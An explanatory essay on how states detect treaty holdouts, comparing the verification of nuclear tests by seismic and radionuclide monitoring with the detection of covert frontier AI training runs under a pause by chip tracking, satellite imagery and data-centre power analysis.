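# Detecting AI holdouts without a test explosion: sanctions, tolerance and matching defection

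## What India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests settled

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert in May 1974 and five more in May 1998. Pakistan followed within three weeks with what it counted as six explosions. A nuclear test shows other governments that a state can build a working device, and for most of the nuclear age they have treated a first test as the point at which a state becomes a nuclear power. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would have no such point to rely on. A state that broke an agreed halt on training the most powerful AI systems would do so inside a data centre, with nothing for a seismometer to record. How much that would matter to other states depends on how much the nuclear tests helped them.

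### The tests of 1974 and 1998

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. *Concern as India explodes A-bomb* (The Press, 1974) put the force at 10 to 15 kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT) and reported that the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission said the aim was to see how well such a blast crushed rock. Two months later, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the lower house that the blast, more than 100 metres underground, was a "nuclear explosion experiment" for peaceful purposes. She denied any intention of developing nuclear weapons and said that India had broken no law or commitment (Parliament of India, 1974). Pakistan's foreign ministry did not accept the peaceful label. The US State Department had already told India in October 1970 that nobody could distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test (Burr, *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program,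 1972-1974*).

India next tested 24 years later, on 11 May 1998, when it set off three devices at the Pokhran range: a fission device, a low-yield device and a thermonuclear device (a hydrogen bomb). It set off two more on 13 May, each below one kiloton. The official announcement, preserved in the Embassy of India's *India conducts nuclear tests* (1998), claimed a "proven capability for a weaponised nuclear programme". *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, a paper that the government laid before parliament later that month, stated that "India is a nuclear weapon state."

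Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, announced five tests on television on 28 May, and his foreign secretary announced one more on 30 May. *South Asia Nuclear Crisis* (Acronym Institute, 1998) collects both statements. Seismic stations at first confirmed only two of the five, according to *Pakistan retaliates with nuclear tests* (Physics World, 1998).

India's announcements in 1974 and 1998 differed more than the explosions did. In 1974 India showed that it could explode a nuclear device but denied that the device was a weapon. In 1998 it dropped the denial, and in the paper to parliament the government credited the new tests with "the removal of doubts". An explosion could establish India's nuclear ability, but the government had to state what that ability was for.

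### Staying outside a treaty and crossing a line

Neither India nor Pakistan ever signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which every member except five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons. Anyone could see this from the list of signatories decades before the 1998 tests. The tests therefore did not break the treaty, though people sometimes remember them that way. India's parliament debated the NPT on 5 April 1968, and Indira Gandhi warned the house that the country might lose foreign aid if it refused to sign. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (1998) summarises Pakistan's position as a willingness to sign when India did.

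Outsiders could not tell from the list how far either state had got. In August 1972 a US intelligence estimate put the chances of an Indian decision to test at "roughly even". A later official post-mortem argued that the evidence had justified 60-40 in favour. Burr's documents also show that, five months before India's test, the US embassy in New Delhi rated an early test as less likely than in previous years. The Congressional Research Service thought that Pakistan had probably gained a weapons capability sometime in the 1980s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, Pakistan's best-known weapons scientist, told a British newspaper just after its tests that the country could have exploded a device at the end of 1984. He had every reason to boast, but if he was right, Pakistan had the capability more than thirteen years before demonstrating it.

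India and Pakistan were open holdouts, states that openly stay outside an agreement others have accepted. A state can also join and then leave publicly, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, more than three years before its first test. A covert defector claims to observe a limit while secretly breaking it, as Iraq did in the 1980s when it pursued a bomb as a member of the treaty. Other governments know that a holdout, or a state that has withdrawn, accepts no obligation, and are uncertain only about how much it has built. They may not suspect a covert defector at all, and a test would reveal both its breach and its capability.

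All of these would be possible under a pause on AI, meaning an agreed or reciprocal halt to AI training above a stated limit. Training is the computation that turns a mass of data into a working model. A frontier training run produces a model at or beyond the most capable level then existing, and occupies many thousands of specialised chips, typically for weeks or months. The limit could be a compute threshold, which caps the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a single model. If a state refused to sign, everyone would know about the refusal, but not whether the state was training anything above the limit. If a state defected covertly, others would not have even a refusal to alert them.

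### Public signals and common knowledge

Suppose ten tenants each hear privately that their landlord means to sell the building. None knows that the others know, so a tenant who would join a rent strike only if others did has no reason to start one. Now suppose the landlord announces the plan in the hallway with all ten present. The tenants learn nothing new about the building, but each now knows that the others know, knows that the others know he knows, and so on. This is common knowledge, and the announcement is a public signal, meaning evidence that all parties see and know the others have seen. Common knowledge matters for any action that is worth taking only if others take it too, and sanctions against a large economy are usually of that kind.

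In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then US national security adviser, applied the point to Israel's nuclear programme. "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself," he wrote, as quoted in the Wilson Center's *Nuclear Tests Are Not What You Think*. He feared that open knowledge of an Israeli bomb might prompt the Soviet Union to give the Arab states a nuclear guarantee. Ideally, he wanted to stop Israel from having the weapon, but his minimum aim was to keep its possession from becoming an established international fact. Washington's later arrangement with Israel roughly achieved that minimum.

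Pakistan had lived with a demonstrated Indian capability since 1974, so its generals can have learned only so much about Indian physics from India's 1998 tests. The tests did change Prime Minister Sharif's position at home and abroad. He said afterwards that the nation "would not have accepted anything less from its leadership", and the Congressional Research Service likewise saw an overwhelming political compulsion to respond in kind. Before India tested on 11 May, a Pakistani prime minister could leave the nuclear question vague. Afterwards, voters, generals and foreign ministries were watching to see what he would do, and doing nothing had become a visible choice. The United States imposed sanctions on India on 13 May and spent the two weeks between the Indian and Pakistani tests trying to persuade him to hold back, but failed.

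A few hours before Pakistan announced its own nuclear explosions, its ambassador Munir Akram asked the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva whether NPT members accepted India's description of itself as a nuclear-weapon state. He said nobody could expect Pakistan to sign anything further until they answered. Governments could have put off that question indefinitely if India had not tested and its status had remained a matter for intelligence estimates.

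### Five useful properties of a test

A government deciding how to respond to another state's nuclear programme got five things from a test that it rarely gets from other evidence.

1. A test happens at one moment. India could give the time to the minute. By contrast, Khan dated Pakistan's first enrichment of uranium to April 1978 and its first weapons-grade material to 1983, and no day in those five years forced a decision on anyone else.

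2. Many parties can detect it. Seismic stations in many countries record an underground explosion, so no government has to take another's word for it. Outsiders picked up even North Korea's first test in 2006, which yielded less than one kiloton, as the political scientist Hymans (2010) points out in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*

3. Outsiders can usually attribute it. An underground test happens beneath some state's territory, and in South Asia both governments claimed theirs the same day. The open sea is another matter: South Africa may have exploded a device in the South Atlantic in 1979, and the argument over whether it did has never closed.

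4. It is hard to deny. It is, as Hymans puts it, "hard to argue with several kilotons of instantaneously released energy". India contested only the purpose of its 1974 explosion.

5. It demonstrates the capability itself, where a stock of material or a set of blueprints is only a step towards it. How much capability is less certain. Hymans puts the 1974 yield at perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, far below the figure in the press, and Indian scientists wanted another test before they fielded weapons. Even after the 1998 tests India needed at least a year's more work before it could credibly claim a usable force.

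Plenty of evidence has only some of these properties. A military parade is public, happens on a known date and leaves no doubt about who is responsible, but displaying a missile does not show that its warhead would explode. A defector's documents may be very convincing to the intelligence service that holds them, but nobody else will have seen them.

### The first test against the stock of fissile material

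In his *Nonproliferation Review* article, Hymans defended the first test as the line between states with and without nuclear weapons. He argued against drawing the line at a "significant quantity" of fissile material, meaning enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. That measure had gained ground since the early 1990s.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter and two co-authors made a serious argument for the rival measure in 1979. They reasoned that if a state can assemble a weapon within days or hours, no warning can arrive in time to be useful, so other states have to treat it as already armed. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the International Atomic Energy Agency until 2009, similarly spoke of "virtual" nuclear weapon states. On this view, it is too late to prevent anything by the time a test explosion occurs.

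Hymans would keep the test explosion as the mark of a nuclear-weapon state. He argues that acquiring nuclear weapons is a revolutionary act in international politics, and that a sudden public explosion, unlike a growing stockpile, fits such an act and leaves less room for political spin. The NPT also uses this criterion, since Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a device before 1 January 1967. Hymans replies to the objection that a test comes too late by saying that a first test normally comes before a usable arsenal, which gives other states some time to think.

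He also thinks that the fissile-material measure is unreliable in practice, and his main example is North Korea. In November 1993 a US intelligence estimate put the chance that the country already had one or two weapons at better than even. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress that it did have them. James Kelly, a former US assistant secretary of state, remarked in 2005 that a test "would just tell us what we already know". The test came in October 2006 and was the weakest first test in history. In 2008 North Korea handed over some 18,000 pages of records, which reportedly showed that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. If so, the original estimate was wrong about the material as well as the bomb.

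This is good evidence that getting from material to a working weapon can take a long time. It is weaker evidence about how much material North Korea had, because the records came from North Korea and a failed device still contains plutonium. Hymans also doubted American claims about a North Korean uranium enrichment programme, but in November 2010 the country showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant. Even this underestimate supports his underlying complaint that outsiders have to guess at the size of a hidden stockpile, and that their guesses are open to political abuse. Counting another state's AI chips would raise a similar difficulty, since chips, like plutonium, are an input from which somebody has to infer the product.

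His last objection concerns incentives. If holding material is enough to make a state "nuclear", more states can easily claim the status, and leaders no longer face the momentous choice that has deterred many of them. In February 2010, for example, within weeks of the article's appearance online, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared his country a "nuclear state" because its scientists had enriched uranium to 20 per cent, as *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (2026) recounts.

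Israel is the main exception to the rule that a test separates nuclear from non-nuclear states. It has had operational nuclear weapons probably since 1973 and perhaps since 1967, has apparently never tested one, and does not officially acknowledge having any. Many states have built a bomb in secret, but Israel kept the secret after it had one. Hymans regards the case as unique and unattractive to imitators, because the silence has made Israel's signals to its enemies less clear and held back debate at home. Of the ten states he counts as having crossed the line, the only other one that probably fielded weapons without testing first was Pakistan, briefly and on a small scale. He would therefore keep the test as the basic measure and put an asterisk beside any military-run programme that has enough material for a bomb.

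Shire's reply, *A Nuanced Approach to Nuclear Weapons Analysis* (2010), observed that ten states are not many to generalise from but otherwise accepted his conclusion. She also doubted that Israel's example would deter others, since Iran might well decide that an untested arsenal would bring it regional power, while a test would bring isolation and war. American officials have since judged Iran by its nuclear material, without a test. Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio calling Iran "in essence" a threshold nuclear weapon state because it had enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

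According to Hymans, US intelligence learned of the Israeli and Pakistani weapons very shortly after each state fielded them, even without a test. Washington therefore lost little warning in either case, and it could still choose whether to tell anyone else, which a test would have prevented.

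## How a nuclear explosion is detected, and when it is not

Foreign seismic stations can reveal an underground nuclear test, but only if the explosion is big enough. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020, and the seismic signal was so faint that specialists could not agree on whether there had been an explosion.

### From the blast to a confirmed test

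A nuclear device fired in a tunnel or shaft vaporises the rock around it and sends out a pressure pulse, which soon weakens into ordinary seismic waves. P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock as sound does air, travel fastest, at about eight kilometres a second over long distances. A station 700 kilometres away therefore starts recording within a minute and a half. S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side, arrive later.

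The ground is never completely still, so each station has to pick the signal out from small background tremors. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the routine method. Software divides the average strength of ground motion over the last few moments by the average over a longer period, and logs an arrival when the ratio passes a set value. Many stations are arrays of instruments spread over several kilometres. Combining their records improves sensitivity by roughly the square root of their number, so sixteen instruments can improve it up to fourfold. A data centre in Vienna then searches for a single place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations, and analysts review the result.

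Analysts next have to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and puts much of its energy into P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces relatively stronger S-waves. Many earthquakes also begin far deeper than people can drill, so an event's depth can help rule out an explosion. Analysts can also compare an event with older records from the same place. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) makes this comparison for a magnitude 4.8 event close to China's Lop Nor test site, and finds that it looked more like the region's earthquakes than like past nuclear tests.

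For an event of that size, the evidence can therefore show that a state did not conduct a nuclear test, as well as that it did. This matters because a false alarm, meaning evidence of defection by a state that is in fact complying, can also do damage. When people on social media claimed that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests, Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, was able to reject the claim, Rudaw reported.

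A large enough chemical explosion would shake the ground in much the same way as a nuclear one, so seismic waves do not show whether an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive gas gives the best proof, but only if it leaks out and the wind carries it to a detector. Nuclear fission produces several radioactive forms of xenon, which can seep out through cracks because it does not react with rock. The most useful form loses half its radioactivity in about five days, so stations have only a few weeks to detect it. After North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, the United States found radioactive debris in air it had sampled two days later, and a station in northern Canada detected xenon after about two weeks. After the second test, in 2009, no station reported any radioactive xenon from it.

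The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the main public network for detecting nuclear explosions. The network has 307 of its 337 planned facilities in operation. They monitor waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactivity. The CTBTO (2026) puts its detection threshold at roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and says that it detected all six North Korean tests.

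### Turning magnitude into yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of a test from its body-wave magnitude, which they calculate from the size of the P-waves at distant stations after correcting for distance. Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine (1992), in *Seismic yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River test site*, published a relation that others have since used widely for hard rock:

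m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here m_b is the body-wave magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton blast has a magnitude of 4.45, and each tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75. Solving for the yield gives Y = 10^((m_b − 4.45) / 0.75).

Stations around the world measured a magnitude of about 5.2 for India's main test on 11 May 1998, which corresponds to a yield of 10 kilotons under the relation above. India's scientists announced 43 kilotons for the thermonuclear device, 12 for the fission device and 0.2 for the smallest, a total of about 55 kilotons, which should have produced a magnitude of almost 5.8. The seismologist Terry Wallace, whose work the Congressional Research Service summarised, estimated the total yield at 10 to 15 kilotons and saw no sign of more than one blast. India said it had fired the three devices together, in which case their waves would have overlapped.

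The yield estimate depends heavily on the rock. A commonly used relation for the Nevada test site, where warmer rock at depth absorbs more of the energy, is m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, which gives about 38 kilotons for the same magnitude of 5.2. Outside seismologists preferred the hard-rock relation because the crust under Rajasthan is old and stable. Indian government scientists replied that waves from the simultaneous blasts had partly cancelled one another. But K. Santhanam, a senior defence scientist who had helped to run the tests, said in 2009 that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its design. Everyone knew within the day that India had set off a nuclear explosion, but more than a decade later Indians who had worked on it still disagreed about whether the hydrogen bomb had worked.

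Pakistan's claimed yield was also higher than Wallace's estimate. The scientist reported to have run its programme put the tests of 28 May at 40 to 45 kilotons, while Wallace put them at 9 to 12.

The Vienna data centre measured a magnitude of 4.1 for North Korea's 2006 test, which gives an estimated yield of 10^((4.1 − 4.45) / 0.75), or about 0.34 kilotons. The US Geological Survey's magnitude of 4.3 gives 0.63 kilotons, so a difference of 0.2 in magnitude nearly doubles the estimated yield. Both results are consistent with the official American estimate of less than one kiloton.

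By the same relation, an explosion at the network's threshold of 500 tonnes should have a magnitude of about 4.2. This agrees well with Kitov's finding that the organisation's reviewed catalogue for the region around Lop Nur starts to miss events below about 4.0. By the lower estimate, the North Korean test was under 500 tonnes and the network still detected it, so the threshold is better read as the size at which detection becomes dependable than as a hard limit.

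### Warning and confirmation

India's tests in May 1998 appear to have completely surprised American intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service. In late 1995, the United States had reportedly talked an earlier Indian government out of testing. By most accounts, the American ambassador showed Indian officials a satellite photograph of the preparations, and Indian engineers used what they learned from it to hide their work in 1998.

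There were also political clues. In April 1998 the new governing coalition promised in a published programme to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". That month Indian leaders reportedly assured visiting American officials that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. Retired admiral David Jeremiah, who led an inquiry for the CIA, concluded that analysts had expected the new government to weigh the drawbacks of a test much as the American government would have.

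Because of this failure, the United States lost its chance to dissuade India again. But the failure did not delay confirmation of the test, which came from seismometers and from India itself and did not depend on anyone watching the site beforehand. A government that only needs to respond after a test can do without early warning, as long as the confirmation is reliable.

Seismic detection was not reliable for the two smaller devices that India announced on 13 May. India gave their combined yield as 700 or 800 tons (the published figures differ). Wallace found no seismic trace of any explosion that day and calculated that anything above 100 to 150 tons would have left one. Either the devices yielded much less than India claimed or something about the site muffled the explosions. Either way, the tests became known only because India announced them.

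### Muffling a blast in a cavity

India did not want to hide its small tests, but a state that did could try to make a larger explosion look small through a method called decoupling. A device packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks the surrounding rock and sends strong seismic waves through the ground. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and presses on the walls more gently, so the rock springs back and much less energy escapes as seismic waves.

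Both superpowers tried decoupling during the Cold War. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, cite Sterling, an American test in a salt dome in Mississippi. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, states that decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of at least 20 to 40. At a factor of 40, a ten-kiloton explosion would look like one of 250 tonnes and fall below the network's threshold.

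Someone still has to find or dig the cavity, which may be visible to satellites. Kitov adds that vaporised material can leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers did not detect.

### The alleged test at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired, US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "China has conducted nuclear explosive tests" and that it had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons (Ford, 2026, *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*). He dated one test to 22 June 2020 and said China had used decoupling to hide its activities. American compliance reports had raised concerns about Lop Nur since 2019, but with much less detail.

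The same day, the CTBTO answered that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date in question, and that later, closer analysis had not changed this. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at Middlebury College, also searched the public seismic data and found no signature of an explosion near the site (Michigan Public, 2026).

Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, offered evidence from a station in eastern Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, which had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports him saying that there was very little possibility that it was "anything but an explosion, a singular explosion", and that the data did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast. The station belongs to the CTBTO's network, and on 17 February the organisation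 confirmed that it had detected two very small events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

For comparison, ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, even the weakest test shook the ground more than a hundred times as strongly as the June 2020 event.

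It is still unclear whether the event was an explosion. Ben Dando, who heads seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring institute, said the ratio of the different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thought the event might have been natural. "We can't really confirm or deny whether a nuclear test took place," he told Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

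SWP suggests that the first event was a blast in a cavity and the second was the cavity's collapse. Collapses do sometimes follow tests, as one did eight and a half minutes after North Korea's sixth. But Stone (2026), in *Alleged Chinese nuclear blast may reignite testing*, writes that such closely spaced jolts could be either a blast and a collapse or a pair of earthquakes. The published coordinates also fit the collapse theory badly, because they put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, and a cavity would collapse at the site of the blast. With signals this weak, the coordinates could be well off, but then they are also poor evidence for linking the events to a particular tunnel.

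Experts have disagreed about whether small seismic events were explosions. In 2017, three weeks after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, China's earthquake administration called a magnitude 3.4 event there a "suspected explosion", while the CTBTO thought it was unlikely to be man-made, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'*.

If the June 2020 event was an explosion, estimates of its size depend on whether China decoupled it. For a blast in direct contact with the rock, SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department, and Dando suggested perhaps tens of tons. The hard-rock relation gives about 5 tons, although the event's magnitude of 2.75 is far below the range of the tests used to derive that relation. For a decoupled blast, SWP estimates 200 to 400 tons or more, and Dando allowed for hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

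SWP argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear device, because the chemical explosions that the test ban permits are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is large only if there was a cavity. Without a cavity, the yield would be 10 tons, which is about the size of chemical charges that the United States has set off in Nevada to improve its monitoring, according to *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026).

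Other evidence has not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, though they note that the site is large and that a test might leave no visible signs. Kitov ran the network's data for 21 to 23 June through a more sensitive method, which searches for signals shaped like those of known events. It produced 30 candidate events in the wider region, most at times of day that suggested mining and other industrial activity. He identified none as a test, but analysts had not yet reviewed the automatic results.

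China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to manufacture an excuse for new American tests, which President Trump had ordered in October 2025. Both governments have an interest in the answer. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic data. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the claim seriously because it may rest on such intelligence and fits years of construction at the site. SWP judged in August 2026 that the evidence was inconclusive, but that Germany should seriously consider the possibility that China had tested.

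The public record establishes that a small event occurred near Lop Nur, but it provides only weak evidence that the event was an explosion and almost none that it was nuclear. Even proof of a nuclear yield might not show that China meant to break the ban. Rodgers and Bermudez note that an American safety experiment in 1957 unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons, and that China could have had a similar accident.

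On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect a decoupled blast, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Others have proposed detectors for neutrinos, particles that a fission explosion emits in an intense burst and that pass through rock unhindered. A country could use such detectors to show that an explosion at its test site had not been nuclear.

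For now, a nuclear test gives every government the same clear evidence only if its yield is above about 500 tonnes, or higher if the tester can decouple the explosion. Below that threshold, an accuser has to ask others to trust its analysis, and an innocent state has little evidence to clear itself. The test-ban treaty provides mechanisms that could address such disputes, but nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States.

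## What an AI training run reveals to outsiders

An AI training run uses electricity, heats a building and produces a file on a disk. A data centre that serves a chatbot to customers also uses electricity and heats a building, so neither sign alone shows that a training run is under way. Foreign governments can still learn a good deal about a run without the trainer's cooperation, but mostly long before it starts or some time after it ends.

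### The size of a large run

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that came out in 2022, and analysts use it as a unit, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents". Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from a Californian institute that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, uses a figure of 990 trillion. Chips spend part of any run waiting for data from one another, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of the peak. The run then takes

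5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 145 days. That speed applies to arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Most frontier runs now seem to use 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research organisation compiles its public database of AI data centres. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so at the same utilisation the run could take about 73 days.

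The power needed is easier to estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 10 megawatts (MW) for every 10,000 H100s, which makes 100 MW here. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, giving 114 MW, and then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overheads. The whole site would need 137 to 160 MW. Starting instead from Nvidia's rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server raises the range to 174 to 204 MW. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of electricity for computing equipment, the site would cost about $4.3 billion.

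Epoch AI found that the largest site in the world in September 2024 was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 100,000 H100s. The size of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of the computing equipment at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The example run would use about a ninth of New Carlisle's capacity, or less with newer chips, which do more work per watt.

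### Before the run

A government that wants to know who could carry out such a run can start with the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming an owner, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as the example needs, although they are presumably scattered among many owners with nothing to hide.

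In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow, while a covert data centre may be hard to find.

Most data centres are not covert, and large ones are easy to recognise from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the usual features: big flat-roofed halls, rows of backup generators, cooling equipment with visible fans and an electrical substation. A hall of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

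Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google data centre in Omaha, its analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooler for another and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time.

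Outsiders can use these methods in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land clearing began, to June 2025, when the first building began operating. To judge which buildings were running, analysts looked for the coloured smears that turning fan blades leave in satellite images, vapour above the cooling towers and cars outside. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing power. Epoch AI expected another building to raise these figures to about 104,000 and 216 MW in December, slightly more than the example run needs.

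The evidence for the chip count is weaker than the evidence for the power. Satellites cannot photograph the chips, so Epoch AI inferred which chip models Huawei had installed and assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were in use, a figure reported for the surrounding area. If all the racks were in use, the site's capacity would be about a third higher.

### Earlier warning than a bomb programme

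On this evidence, other governments could expect earlier warning of a large AI project than they have often had of a nuclear one. India's 1998 nuclear tests, for example, took American intelligence by surprise. Anyone who bought satellite images could have followed Horinger for three years before it reached the size of the example. Even the fastest builders take a little under two years to turn empty land into a working site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A state can put centrifuges under a mountain, but a data centre that uses 150 MW has to release 150 MW of heat somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

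The evidence is also public, so a government that wanted to raise the alarm about Horinger could point to pictures that its rivals and allies can buy themselves. The United States had no evidence as clear to support its accusation about Lop Nur.

This advantage would help most against a country that had no large data centres when a pause began. But construction reveals only capacity, because the same halls and chips can train a forbidden model or run an existing one for customers. A limit on training alone would leave everyone free to build them, and the United States and China have already built many. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 must have roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents and could complete the example run in under two weeks.

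Once a stock of AI chips exists, knowing about it leaves other governments little time to act, as Albert Wohlstetter argued of fissile material. They had long warning of the Colossus 2 data center, but that warning period would have ended before the pause started.

Public coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database included 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest is probably in sites below 100 MW, which are each harder to find. Some larger buildings are also difficult to assess. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

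### During the run

A site's heat shows when it is operating. DataCentreNews UK describes a thermal satellite image of a large American bitcoin mine in which the active parts stand out from the dormant ones. A thermal image of the transformers and cooling equipment at an AI site would not reveal what the chips inside were calculating.

Electricity records add little, even if a foreign government can obtain them, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

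A government may know that a site does AI work without knowing whether anyone there is training a frontier model. The operator may be serving customers or doing smaller-scale research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an earlier estimate that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and only a minority to final training runs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power unless somebody checks who the customers are, though ChinaTalk hopes the government has better secret information.

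Finer measurements might separate training from other work. In most large runs, all the chips calculate for a moment and then exchange results before any can begin the next step. Power use drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. A site that answers users' questions usually has no such rhythm, because the questions arrive at irregular times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated the power use of data centres and wrote a program to search for this rhythm (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in one per cent of the five-minute periods in which the site was running its declared work.

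A day contains 288 such periods, so anyone who acted on each result separately would wrongly accuse a compliant site about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over 24 hours, which reduced the false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days. They also tested several ways an operator might disguise the rhythm. Even with the most successful disguise, the program detected 87 per cent of runs within a day. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed for training.

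These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation, and nobody has yet repeated them at a large data centre. Some innocent work, such as running a finished model on a large batch of test questions, has a similar rhythm. So does a small, permitted training run, and the method does not measure a run's size. Above all, somebody has to fit a meter at the site and protect it from tampering, so a government could use this method only where the other side had granted access. Two years earlier, Scher and Thiergart thought that a determined state could probably defeat attempts to classify its computing from power readings.

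### Many sites and many people

Outsiders can find the example site because it is large, but smaller sites are much harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey in which only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres had one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found every one above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 chips if the owner is not hiding them, but they think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

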